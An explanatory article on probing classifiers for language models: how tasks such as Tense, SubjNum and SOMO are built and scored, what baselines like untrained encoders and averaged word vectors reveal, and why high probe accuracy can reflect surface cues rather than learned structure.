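# Why Linguistic Probing Tasks for Language Models Are Kept Simple, and What Their Results Can Show

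## What is a probing task?

A probing task tests what information a neural language model's internal vectors contain. A researcher picks one linguistic property, such as the tense of a sentence's main verb, and gathers sentences labelled for it. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from only the vectors the model computes for those sentences. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the vectors carry information about tense. Researchers in natural language processing began using the method around 2015, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

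Researchers use probing tasks because they cannot tell what a neural network's vectors encode just by reading them. A network cannot work on words directly, so it turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand) and passes these vectors through layers of arithmetic, each of which produces new vectors. Each vector is a representation, or embedding, of the word or sentence it stands for. Training adjusts the network until it performs a task such as translation, but nobody decides what each number means. No entry is labelled "past tense", though that information may still be there, spread over many entries.

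### One experiment, step by step

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) presents ten probing tasks for English sentences. One of them, Tense, has two possible answers, present and past.

To build the labelled data, Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and ran them through a parser, a program that assigns grammatical structure. They used the parser's tag for the verb of the main clause as the label, so "She says he left" would count as present. They used 100,000 sentences to train the classifier, 10,000 to tune its settings and 10,000 for the final test, half of them past and half present. If "barked" is the main verb of a training sentence, it is never the main verb of a test sentence, so a classifier cannot pass by memorising a list of main verbs.

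The encoder is the model under examination. One encoder that Conneau and colleagues probed was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word, once from each end. It had learned to translate English into French from about two million sentences of the Europarl corpus, together with a second network, the decoder, which produced the French. Probing needs only the encoder. The LSTM produces one vector per word, and Conneau and colleagues merged these into a single sentence vector by keeping the largest value at each position. If the vectors of a three-word sentence began with 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9, the sentence vector would begin with 0.9. This method produces vectors of the same size for sentences of any length.

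The experimenter then freezes the encoder, so that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. If training on the tense labels could still change the encoder, it would learn tense during the test, and the score would reflect what the encoder can learn instead of what its vectors already held.

The researchers then train the classifier, called the probe, on sentence vectors paired with labels. The probe never receives the words themselves. The researchers used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a hidden layer of 50 to 200 units between the vector and the answer. Training changes only the probe's weights.

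Finally, the probe predicted the tense of the 10,000 test sentences from their vectors. It was right for 89.5 per cent of them, whereas always giving the same answer would have been right for half.

So the vectors contain information about tense in a form that a small network can pick up, but this does not show that the encoder learned about tense by learning to translate. Conneau and colleagues ran the same test on an untrained encoder with the same architecture and random weights, and the probe reached 89.2 per cent, a difference of only 30 sentences in 10,000. The untrained encoder's input consists of ready-made word vectors that already reflect tense, and the random weights evidently leave much of that information recoverable.

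The result is also odd because the score is above the task's human upper bound of 85 per cent, which is meant to estimate the highest accuracy one can reasonably expect. That figure comes from one of the researchers, who checked 200 test sentences and found the parser's label correct in 85 per cent of them. But the probe's answers are scored against the parser's labels, including the wrong ones, so a probe scores higher if it reproduces some of the parser's mistakes.

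### The same experiment in symbols

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the parts of a probing experiment in notation that makes it easier to see what a score depends on.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tense experiment |
|---|---|---|
| f | The original model, which maps an input x to an output | The translation system |
| D_O | The data on which f was trained | English sentences with French translations |
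| f_l(x) | The representation of x at layer l of f | The sentence vector |
| z | The property of interest | Present or past tense |
| D_P | The probing dataset, which pairs inputs x with labels z | The 120,000 labelled sentences |
| g | The probe, which maps f_l(x) to a guess at z | The MLP |

Belinkov writes the result as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where PERF is some measure of performance, here accuracy. People tend to quote the number as a fact about f alone. The results of Conneau and colleagues show what happens to it when one of the other parts changes:

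- With a linear classifier (logistic regression) in place of the MLP, the same vectors give 87.8 per cent instead of 89.5. Here only g has changed.
- With German instead of French as the target language, the same architecture gives 90.5 per cent. With training on natural language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, it gives 86.7. These are changes of D_O and of the training objective.
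- If the French-trained encoder passes on its last internal state instead of the largest values, the score is 88.1 per cent. This is a change in f.

Each of these shifts is larger than the 0.3 points that separate the trained encoder from the untrained one.

There is no equally clean comparison for the probing dataset D_P, but the dataset could also affect a probe's score. *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (Shi, Padhi and Knight, 2016) introduced the tense task, and Conneau and colleagues could not tell whether that version used different verbs in its training and test sentences. If it did not, a probe could have raised its score by memorising verbs, with no change in the encoder. Belinkov notes that researchers have done little work on the effect of a probing dataset's size and composition.

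Belinkov also mentions an information-theoretic interpretation, in which training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information I(z; h) between the property z and the representation h, the number of bits by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. With two equally common tenses, the uncertainty starts at one bit. A probe with an error rate p leaves at most H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The tense probe has an error rate of 0.105, so H(p) is about 0.48 and the vectors must hold at least 0.52 bits about tense, give or take sampling error. A better probe might extract more, so a probing score gives only a lower bound on the information in the vectors, and a low score is rather weak evidence that a property is missing.

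### Three things called "simple"

Writers on probing use "simple" to describe the question, the input or the probe. An experiment can be simple in one of these respects but not another.

A simple probing task tests for one linguistic property, while a downstream task, an application-like test such as sentiment classification, draws on many abilities at once. Conneau and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but it doesn't need to" as a subjective statement. It is hard to say how the system, or even a person, does this. They prefer narrow tasks because the results should be easier to interpret and the data easier to control for bias. A simple task can still be difficult. One of their ten tasks is to sort sentences into eight classes by the depth of their parse tree, the branching diagram of a sentence's grammatical structure. This is a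 single property, but they would not expect an untrained person to be consciously aware of it.

A simple input is a single vector, but *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) used three in its test of whether a sentence vector preserves word order. The probe received one vector for the sentence and one for each of two words in it, and had to predict which word came earlier. It scored 70 per cent, where chance is 50, even with sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors, which ignores order. Adi and colleagues point to the tendency of some words to precede others in English. A probe that receives both word vectors can exploit that tendency without using the sentence vector, so its score does not measure only what the sentence vector preserves.

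Conneau and colleagues therefore reworked the tasks. Adi and colleagues had tested for word content by giving the probe a sentence vector and a word vector and having it predict whether the word occurs in the sentence. In the new version, the probe gets only the sentence vector and must predict which of 1,000 fixed words the sentence contains.

A simple probe is usually a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers according to the total:

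score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

For tense, a positive score could mean "past" and a negative one "present". With more than two classes, the probe computes one weighted sum per class and predicts the class with the largest sum. An MLP probe adds one or more hidden layers, so it can respond to combinations of entries that no weighted sum captures. Conneau and colleagues chose an MLP for most of their tasks in case the encoders store some properties non-linearly. Their tense experiment has a simple question and input, but its probe is an MLP and so is not simple in this strict sense.

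### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces probing to two papers at the same conference in 2015, both about vectors for single words. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to predict a word's part of speech, case, gender, number or tense from its vector, across seven languages from Basque to Swedish. Linear classifiers were attractive because they divide the space of vectors into convex regions, one for each class, so high accuracy means that the vectors for past-tense verbs, for example, lie together in one region.

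For each task, Köhn also reported a floor, the accuracy of always choosing the most common class, and a rough ceiling, the accuracy of giving each word its own most common label. The second is a ceiling because a form like "put" is sometimes present and sometimes past, and a fixed word vector cannot distinguish the two uses. The better vectors came close to the ceiling on all tasks.

The other paper, *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015), had little to do with grammar. It used logistic regression to predict facts in the Freebase knowledge base from vectors for country and city names, which were learned from news text. The classifier ranked countries by telephone calling code far better than a baseline that guessed the average, but it did worse than that baseline on the numeric ISO country codes. Gupta and colleagues explain that calling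 codes follow geography, which affects how people write about a country, while ISO codes run roughly in alphabetical order.

Work on whole sentences followed within a year. Shi and colleagues tested whether a translation encoder learns the syntax of the source language as a by-product of its training. In 2016, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik looked for specific semantic information in sentence vectors. Adi and colleagues tested for a sentence's length, its words and their order, which they considered the most basic facts about it.

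A probe can detect a property that the representation was never trained to record. Adi and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell the length of a sentence from the average of its word vectors. It chose the correct one of eight length classes in 45 to 65 per cent of cases, against 20 per cent for always choosing the most common class. The entries of word vectors scatter around zero, so an average over more words lies closer to zero, and the probe can estimate the number of words from the size of the averaged vector.

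Conneau and colleagues then expanded the work to ten tasks and three encoder architectures, and released the data. Belinkov reports that Alain and Bengio had proposed the same idea in computer vision in 2016, and lists them among the advocates of linear probes.

The definition has hardly changed since. Barez and colleagues define a probe as a classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. They take high accuracy to mean that the property can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it. Researchers must now also decide where to probe, because a large language model produces a vector for every word piece at every layer.

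In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) probed two models of the Llama family, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. One task used five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the witness". They tried to predict a property, such as whether the subject or the object is animate, from the final-layer vector of each word in turn. Llama processes text from left to right, so a word's vector reflects that word and the ones before it. As expected, probes on the smaller model had severe difficulty predicting properties of a noun that came later in the sentence. Probes on BERT, an older model whose vectors draw on both sides of a word, did well from every position.

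Feng and colleagues then probed versions of Llama that had received extra training to use context in both directions. The probes could now also predict properties of later words, but in the smaller model their accuracy dropped the further the noun came after the probed word. Another round of training, which teaches a model to represent related sentences similarly, largely removed that loss.

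## Why are probing questions kept simple, and does that make the answers unambiguous?

Researchers keep probing questions simple so that a good score has few possible explanations, but some ambiguity remains. A probe that gives the right tense may be relying on the main verb, on other verbs in the sentence, or on word vectors that the encoder merely passed along, and accuracy alone does not show which. Still, these explanations are easier to identify and test for a simple question than for a task such as sentiment classification.

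Conneau and colleagues give a third reason for their approach, besides easier interpretation and easier control of biases. The method works with any encoder architecture that produces a vector for each sentence.

Probing tasks work with any encoder because they need only its output vectors, but this has little to do with their simplicity. Downstream tasks also need only vectors, and Conneau and colleagues ran eleven of them on the same encoders. Working with any encoder is an advantage over methods such as visualising a network's internal states or deleting some of them to see what changes. Those methods depend on the architecture, so they can't be used to compare, say, an LSTM with a convolutional network. But a probe that receives only finished vectors cannot show how the information got into them, which becomes a problem when untrained encoders do well.

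### Why not use downstream tasks?

In the slides for their 2018 conference talk, Conneau and colleagues show two tasks side by side. The first is natural language inference. In the example, the premise describes people walking outside a row of shops, the hypothesis describes dogs barking there while a cat teases them, and the correct label is "contradiction". The second is a probing task called SubjNum, which asks whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural. For the example "The hobbits waited patiently", the answer is plural.

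To solve the shop example by understanding it, a system has to work out who is doing what in each sentence, assume that both sentences describe the same scene, and see that they cannot both be true. If it fails, the error could lie in any of these steps. It could also succeed without any of them, for instance because the two sentences have few nouns in common. The hobbit example requires only finding the subject and its number.

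There is good evidence that systems can take such shortcuts. Conneau and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Lai and Hockenmaier that checking for negation words gives good accuracy on SICK, a widely used set of sentence pairs for testing inference. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) cites a finding by Bentivogli and colleagues that the presence of negation is enough to identify 86.4 per cent of the pairs labelled as contradictions. It also notes that 98.9 per cent of the pairs made by adding a modifier to a sentence are labelled "entailment", so those pairs can hardly test whether a model understands modifiers.

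Conneau and colleagues tested sentence encoders on the SICK inference task. An encoder trained to translate into French scored 79.3 per cent, and the same architecture with random weights scored 80.8. Always giving the most common answer scores 56.7, so the vectors clearly contain something useful for the task, but the scores don't show what it is.

In their slides, Conneau and colleagues describe their ten tasks as "horse-free". The term presumably refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's body language.

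### Two earlier versions of the argument

Dissatisfaction with downstream tasks goes back further. Belinkov attributes it to the word-vector studies of 2015, which sought a more nuanced evaluation than using the vectors in an application. Adi and colleagues argue that comparing sentence vectors on high-level tasks is too coarse, reveals little about the kind of information in the vectors and does not lead to conclusions that generalise. They instead tested one aspect of a sentence at a time (length, word content or word order). They acknowledge that these are surface properties, so the tests do not measure syntactic or semantic generalisation, and that the tests are not tied to any application.

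Adi and colleagues also rely on simplicity to interpret failure. They assume that if nobody can train a classifier to predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode that property, or at least not in a useful way. A result from Conneau and colleagues shows why that qualification matters. They trained one encoder as an autoencoder, which must produce a vector from which a decoder can reproduce the input sentence, so the vector should contain a good deal of information about the words. Yet a probe that had to pick out which of 1,000 words the sentence contained was right only 17.5 per cent of the time, against 88.8 per cent for the untrained version of the same encoder. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder stores the words in a complex form that their probe cannot easily read. The low score is therefore ambiguous, even though it is hard to think of a simpler question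 than which word occurs in a sentence.

Ettinger and colleagues set a stricter standard than either of the other groups. A reader of "The dog didn't bark, but chased the cat" can tell that there was chasing, that the dog did it, that the cat was chased, and that nothing barked. A good sentence vector should make all of this information available. They argue that to test for it with confidence, the sentences must be varied enough that no cue consistently accompanies the right answer.

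One example task is to decide whether a professor is recommending someone. Sentences with either answer contain the words "professor" and "recommend", so the presence of a word doesn't help. Word order can also mislead. "The professor that liked the school recommended the researcher" contains the sequence "the school recommended", although it was the professor who recommended the researcher.

Ettinger and colleagues did not build the full dataset for this paper, but they ran a small pilot with 1,000 training and 500 test sentences. The probe had to tell whether "school" was the agent of the verb or its patient, the one acted upon. Two kinds of averaged word vectors scored at chance, with 48.0 and 48.6 per cent. Skip-Thought, an encoder that learns by predicting neighbouring sentences and retains word order, scored 91.2. The researchers do not claim that Skip-Thought represents who did what.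 Although they were the group most worried about stray cues, their first experiment still contained one that was easy to spot. The sentences varied only between active and passive, so a fairly simple rule about word order could have solved the task.

### Simple questions with hard answers

A question about a single property can still require an analysis of the whole sentence. For the tree-depth task, Conneau and colleagues measure the longest path from the root of the parse tree to any word, with values from 5 to 12. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, but one example with 22 words and punctuation marks has a depth of only 5 because most of it is a list. The French translation encoder scored 51.7 per cent, far above the 17.9 per cent from always guessing the same class but far below the human upper bound of 84 per cent. The gap between the encoder and the human bound could mean that the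 encoder does not represent depth well, or that the probe could not extract depth from the encoder's representation.

In the SOMO ("semantic odd man out") task, Conneau and colleagues replaced one random noun or verb in half of the sentences, and the probe must classify each sentence as intact or altered. One altered sentence ends "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". They chose replacements so that the new word pairs were about as common as the original ones, because an unusual pair could reveal the change. People recruited online got 81.2 per cent right. A perfect score isn't possible because some replacements make perfectly good sentences, such as one in which someone pulls out a large round onion instead of a cork.

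SOMO has a yes-or-no answer, but it probably doesn't test a single property. Conneau and colleagues say it can require anything from selectional preference (which nouns go with which verbs) to the coherence of a topic. A high score would therefore not show which of these the vectors capture, which was also the complaint about downstream tasks.

The controls can also introduce patterns of their own. On SOMO, a baseline classifier that uses only which words occur scores 38.0 per cent, and one that also uses word pairs scores 39.9. Conneau and colleagues take these below-chance results as confirmation that superficial cues do not give away the replaced word. But reversing every answer of the single-word classifier would give 62 per cent accuracy, so the words do carry information about the answer. The likely cause is a rule meant to prevent memorisation, under which no replacement word is used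 as a replacement in more than one part of the data. A word that signals an altered sentence in training can then appear in the test set only as an original word.

### Redundant sentences

SubjNum, Tense and ObjNum seem much less ambiguous. Each tests for one feature of one word: the number of the subject, the tense of the main verb or the number of the direct object. To answer properly, a probe needs a vector that reflects which tense or number belongs to that word, not just which ones occur in the sentence.

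In most sentences, though, the distinction makes no difference. For example, "She opened the door and saw that he had left" is in the past tense throughout. Conneau and colleagues found that the correct answer is also the majority value in the sentence for 95.2 per cent of the test sentences in Tense, 75.9 per cent in SubjNum and 78.7 per cent in ObjNum.

| Accuracy in per cent | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum |
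|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering with the sentence's majority value | 95.2 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Classifier based on which words occur | 77.7 | 68.9 | 64.0 |
| Averaged word vectors | 89.1 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Untrained encoder | 89.2 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| French translation encoder | 89.5 | 90.3 | 89.1 |

Averaged word vectors do well on all three tasks. An average ignores word order, so it does not mark any word as the main verb, the subject or the object. But word vectors reflect tense and number, so their average will lean towards the tense or number that is more frequent in the sentence. Even the classifier that only looks at which words occur benefits from this. The words it associates most strongly with the past are verbs such as "sensed", "lied" and "announced", while those it associates most strongly with the present include "chuckles" and "frowns". Using different target verbs for training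 and testing does not control for the other verbs in the sentence.

On the Tense task, the best encoder in the study scored 91.5 per cent, less than the 95.2 per cent that a perfect count of tensed verbs would give. These scores therefore do not show that an encoder's vector singles out the main verb.

The number tasks are more informative. Call the share of sentences where the majority value is correct m, and a probe's overall accuracy A. Even if the probe gets all of the majority sentences right, its accuracy b on the remaining sentences must satisfy

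b ≥ (A − m) / (1 − m)

For the French translation encoder on SubjNum, this gives (0.903 − 0.759) / 0.241, or about 60 per cent. So the probe correctly identifies the subject's number in at least about 60 per cent of the sentences that a probe following the majority value would get wrong. On ObjNum the figure is about 49 per cent. On Tense the formula gives no useful bound, because A is smaller than m.

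The same calculation for averaged vectors on SubjNum gives at least 26 per cent, so a simple majority cannot fully explain their results either. Verb agreement is a plausible extra cue, because "was" and "were" show the number of their subject wherever they appear in the sentence, and an average of word vectors will reflect which of the two occurs.

Conneau and colleagues expect redundancy in natural language and do not regard it as a confound. That is fair if the question is whether a sentence vector contains information about tense. But if the question is whether the encoder has worked out which verb is the main one, redundancy is a confound, of the kind a simple task was supposed to avoid. The redundancy comes from their choice of natural sentences. Ettinger and colleagues would generate sentences from a grammar, and are happy to include implausible ones like "blue giraffes interrogate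 the apple", because people can still work out what they mean.

Redundancy also affects more abstract properties. The TopConst task asks for the sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree, with 20 possible answers. Averaged vectors score 68.1 per cent, against 41.9 for the classifier based on single words and 5 for guessing. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the averages reflect parts of speech. A sentence such as "How long before you leave us again?" must contain a question word and will often contain an auxiliary or modal verb. A probe can guess the structure from these kinds of words.

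### Encoders that have learned nothing

Averaged vectors score at or close to chance on the tasks that depend on order or subtle meaning. On SOMO they score 54.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. However, a score well above chance does not by itself show that an encoder has learned something about meaning, because the untrained LSTM encoder from the tense experiment scores 73.3 per cent on SOMO.

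Training did not meaningfully improve the encoder's SOMO score. Conneau and colleagues tested one untrained version of the architecture and seven trained on different tasks. The untrained version and six of the trained ones scored between 73.2 and 73.6, while the one trained on natural language inference scored 62.1. They conclude that whatever this encoder captures about SOMO is already built into its architecture.

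They can explain only part of it. The untrained encoder still starts from fastText vectors, which were learned from large amounts of text, and its random recurrent weights add some information about position. But the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence, so position alone should not help. The architecture matters too. An untrained LSTM that passes on only its last state scores 51.1 per cent, while an untrained convolutional network scores 61.4 per cent.

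Conneau and colleagues then compared the untrained encoder with people on the SOMO sentences that both had judged. About 48 per cent of these were intact. People were lenient and accepted 62 per cent as intact. The probe on the untrained encoder labelled 83 per cent as altered, though only about 52 per cent were. It must therefore have wrongly rejected at least 31 of every 100 sentences, or roughly two-thirds of the intact ones, so its accuracy on this sample was at most 69 per cent.

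People and the probe also make different errors. People accepted "I didn't come here to reunite you", in which "reunite" had replaced "undermine". Nothing in the sentence is odd, but the probe labelled it as altered, which counts as correct. Conneau and colleagues could see no clear reason for many of the probe's rejections of intact sentences. They call the comparison preliminary, but it is a good argument against reading the 73.3 per cent as a weaker form of what people do. The probe seems to be picking up some other trace of the replacement.

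Probing can still show what an encoder gained from training if its scores are compared with those of an untrained encoder. Learning to translate into French raised the score on TopConst from 71.8 to 81.9 per cent, on ObjNum from 81.9 to 89.1, and on CoordInv, which asks whether two joined clauses are in their original order, from 68.3 to 75.4. On Tense and SOMO, the change was 0.3 points or less. A reader who saw only the trained encoder's scores, 89.5 for Tense and 81.9 for TopConst, might well conclude that training had improved the Tense score more.

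By contrast, *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) reports that probes on a randomly initialised BERT were considerably less accurate than probes on the trained model. One probable reason for the difference is that random initialisation also scrambles BERT's input word vectors, whereas Conneau and colleagues left theirs intact. An encoder described as "untrained" may therefore still have good word vectors, which make it a tougher comparison.

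### The neighbouring words

Most later studies probe the vector of a single word instead of a whole sentence, which seems to simplify the task further. Researchers have often assumed that a probe given only one word's vector cannot do any complicated reasoning about the rest of the sentence, so if it can still predict the word's role, the encoder must already have computed that role.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested this assumption by measuring how much information a word's vector contains about the surrounding sentence. They trained a probe with 64 hidden units to take one word's vector and name a word one, two or three positions away, from a vocabulary of 8,282 words. Using BERT's vectors, the probe correctly named the following word up to 62.3 per cent of the time and the preceding word up to 51.2 per cent. Its best score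 was 24.2 per cent at a distance of two words and 14.7 per cent at three. In BERT's lowest layer, where the vectors do not yet reflect context, the scores were between 6 and 12 per cent. With vectors from ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs, the probe scored about 44 per cent for the direct neighbours.

These figures probably underestimate the useful information. A probe that cannot identify the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, which is almost as good for many purposes.

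This gives an alternative explanation for a high probing score, which Kunz and Kuhlmann call the context-only hypothesis. The probe may use only the identities of the neighbouring words and learn on its own to predict the label from them. For instance, a word that follows "the" is probably a noun or an adjective, and a probe can learn this from its training data even if the encoder doesn't represent either category.

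Kunz and Kuhlmann then tested whether limiting the training data would settle the matter. If BERT's middle layers contain grammatical structure in a ready-made form, a probe should learn it from few examples, and the middle layers' advantage over the lowest layer should be greatest when data are scarce. Instead, a probe that had to name the grammatical relation between two words did better with the lowest layer up to 1,024 training examples, and the sixth layer did better only with more data. An informal look at the errors suggested that the lowest layer makes easy regularities, such as the relation between a noun and its article, quicker to learn.

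The size of a vector can affect a probe's result. In an experiment with ELMo, joining each basic word vector to a copy of itself added no information, but the doubled vectors beat the contextual layer over most of the range of training sizes. The original vectors had always done worse than that layer.

The context-only hypothesis is a possibility, but Kunz and Kuhlmann do not show that any particular probe works this way. It is more plausible for some properties than for others. A word's immediate neighbours often settle its part of speech, but they are less help with a subject and verb that are ten words apart, and the information a word's vector carries about other words fades quickly with distance. Kunz and Kuhlmann do show that a probe given only one word's vector can still get information about the rest of the sentence.

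### Surface cues in larger models

The problem persists in newer models. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, studied probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large that ask a simple question about a pair of words: does a grammatical link connect them? For two words with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the basic version, called a structural probe, computes

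d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts the matrix B so that d comes close to the number of steps between the two words in the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The researchers then connect the words of a sentence so that the total distance is as small as possible, and check whether the result includes the correct links.

Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probes are biased towards linking nearby words. To isolate the effect, they generated sentences with a varying number of adverbs between the subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words reduced accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", because "cabinet" is right next to the verb.

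Nested clauses gave an even clearer sign. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did best on "fox" and "protects", which are next to each other, even though they are the most deeply embedded subject and verb and should be the hardest to connect.

Averaging over many links in ordinary sentences hides these errors, because most links in the training text are between adjacent words. Diego-Simón and colleagues mention this imbalance as one possible cause of the bias. They also suggest that the models may store syntax in a non-linear form that such a probe distorts, or may sometimes represent the structure wrongly. The errors alone do not show which of these is the cause.

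Even so, the probes found grammatical links far more accurately than a baseline that relies on the distance between words. They also beat distances computed from the raw vectors without a trained matrix, except in very deep structures and in the nested sentences, where the raw vectors did about as well. How predictable a word was in context made little difference. So the probes detect syntactic structure, but how close words are to each other influences them enough to make them fail on a seven-word sentence.

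### What a narrow question excludes

The table sorts the explanations for a high score by whether a simple question and a simple input rule them out.

| Possible explanation | Ruled out? |
|---|---|
| The system combined several abilities, and one made up for another | Largely, for tense and number. Not for SOMO |
| Another input, such as the vector of a single word, gave the answer away | Yes, if the probe receives only the sentence vector |
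| Sentence length or a memorised target word predicts the label | Only if the builders of the dataset control for it, which is easier when there is one property to balance |
| Other words in the sentence have the same tense or number | No |
| The information comes from the input word vectors | No |
| The architecture preserves a useful trace even with random weights | No |
| The probe works out the answer from neighbouring words | No |
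| Words that belong together usually stand close together | No |
| The probe has memorised its training labels | No, this depends on the probe and the data |

Even when none of these applies, the model itself may make no use of the property.

### The case for baselines

Defenders of probing can reply that Conneau and colleagues themselves published the redundancy figures, along with the scores of averaged vectors and untrained encoders. Readers can then count only the part of a score above these baselines as evidence. The French translation encoder beats averaged vectors by 8.2 points on SubjNum and 20.6 points on CoordInv. It beats them by only 0.4 on Tense, so readers can tell that its Tense score is weak evidence that the encoder adds anything.

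They go too far, though, in describing a healthy gap between the best baseline and the human upper bound on every task except sentence length and word content. On Tense, averaged vectors score 89.1 per cent, above the human upper bound of 85.

Simple tasks also let a researcher remove a suspected cue and run the test again. This is much harder with a task like classifying the sentiment of a film review, where the researcher would have to remove everything that might reveal the sentiment. Adi and colleagues ran two such tests on word order. When they withheld the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words it had to put in order, the score for averaged vectors dropped by only about 3 points, while the score for their LSTM encoder dropped sharply. When they instead shuffled the words of each sentence, the score for averaged vectors fell to chance, while the LSTM's score dropped very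 little. These results showed that the two encoders had reached their original scores in different ways.

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) uses the same strategy to test whether sentence vectors reflect the number of propositions (separate basic statements) in a sentence. Longer sentences contain more propositions, and counting a sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words) gave a correlation of 0.81 with the human annotation, better than two of the three probes. With length held constant, the token count was useless, but the probes still had correlations between 0.40 and 0.49. Among sentences of exactly equal length, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.71 at telling which had more propositions, where chance is 0.5. The token-count baseline was needed to avoid overrating the probes, and the controls for length were needed to avoid dismissing them.

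Probes do not always outperform simple baselines. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) compared probes for question type with statistical classifiers in seven languages. The probes were the most accurate in four of them. In Arabic, the XGBoost classifier reached 97.4 per cent accuracy and the best probe reached 85.7 per cent. Because a statistical baseline did better, the Arabic probe's score cannot be evidence of anything deeper than surface markers, though this does not prove that the probe relied on them.

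Another check is to test probes on data that differs from their training data. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) examined how well grammaticality probes transfer between 40 datasets, each with its own kind of sentence. Accuracy was related to how similar two datasets were in sentence length and vocabulary, but the paper concludes that this similarity does not explain the probes' success. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found worse transfer for a much broader property, the proficiency of language learners. Its probes did well on texts like those they were trained on but lost accuracy on other collections, apparently because they relied on the language and topic of the texts. It would be hard to balance a dataset for everything that varies with proficiency.

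Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that strong baselines are useful but deny that they can establish what a representation contains. A baseline with random weights may store the neighbouring words less well than the trained encoder does. The trained encoder would then score higher even if it represented no grammar, so its lead would not show that it does. They argue that until someone fully understands the vectors, nobody can build a baseline that differs from the encoder only in lacking the property in question.

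This objection is correct, but it applies more to some claims than to others. The SubjNum result shows, under any theory of the encoder, that the French translation encoder's vectors contain more information about the subject than a majority count can explain. It does not show that the encoder represents subjects as such, because that would require ruling out agreement, position and every other cue that correlates with being the subject, and we can never be certain that a list of such cues is complete.

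## How are the labelled datasets built?

The builders of a probing dataset can remove some misleading cues before anyone trains a probe by choosing which sentences to include, which words can be targets, and how to split the examples between training and testing. Conneau and colleagues relied heavily on such choices, and many later builders have copied or adapted their method.

"What you can cram into a single $&!#* vector" (Conneau et al., 2018) sets four requirements for its probing tasks. Each task should need only a single sentence vector as input and allow for a training set large enough for an MLP probe. The builders should control nuisance variables, which are features such as sentence length or telltale words that correlate with the label. Together, the tasks should cover a wide range of properties, from the words in a sentence to whether the sentence makes sense.

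The sentences come from the Toronto Book Corpus, a large collection of fiction. The Stanford Parser identified each word's part of speech, each sentence's phrases and the grammatical links between words. Nobody had to label the 120,000 sentences per task by hand, so building the datasets took little more than computing time, but the labels include the parser's mistakes.

### The ten tasks

| Group | Task | What the probe must predict | Example and answer |
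|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | SentLen | The number of words, in six bins | "She had not come all this way…" (21 words): 21–25 |
| Surface | WC | Which one of 1,000 words the sentence contains | "Helen took a pen from her purse and wrote something…": "wrote" |
| Syntactic | BShift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | "This new was information": yes |
| Syntactic | TreeDepth | The depth of the parse tree, from 5 to 12 | "… my past, my fears, and my thoughts were my business": 5 |
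| Syntactic | TopConst | The sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree: one of the 19 most common, or "other" | "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine": adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop |
| Semantic | Tense | Whether the main verb is present or past | "She says he left": present |
| Semantic | SubjNum | Whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural | "The hobbits waited patiently": plural |
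| Semantic | ObjNum | Whether the direct object of the main clause is singular or plural | "The dog chased two cats": plural |
| Semantic | SOMO | Whether a different noun or verb has replaced the original one | "… if it was real or a spoonful": yes |
| Semantic | CoordInv | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories": yes |

All the examples except those for Tense and ObjNum come from the paper or the conference slides of Conneau and colleagues.

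Building the SentLen, WC and BShift datasets requires no grammatical analysis. A program counts the words in each sentence for SentLen, looks for words from a list for WC, and swaps two adjacent words for BShift. The WC list contains words ranked between 2,000 and 3,000 by frequency. Each WC sentence contains exactly one of them, because a sentence with two would have two correct labels.

TreeDepth and TopConst use the parser's phrase structure. In "The anger in his voice surprised even himself", the top level consists of a noun phrase ("the anger in his voice"), a verb phrase and a full stop. TopConst labels depend only on this top level, while TreeDepth labels also depend on the structure inside the phrases.

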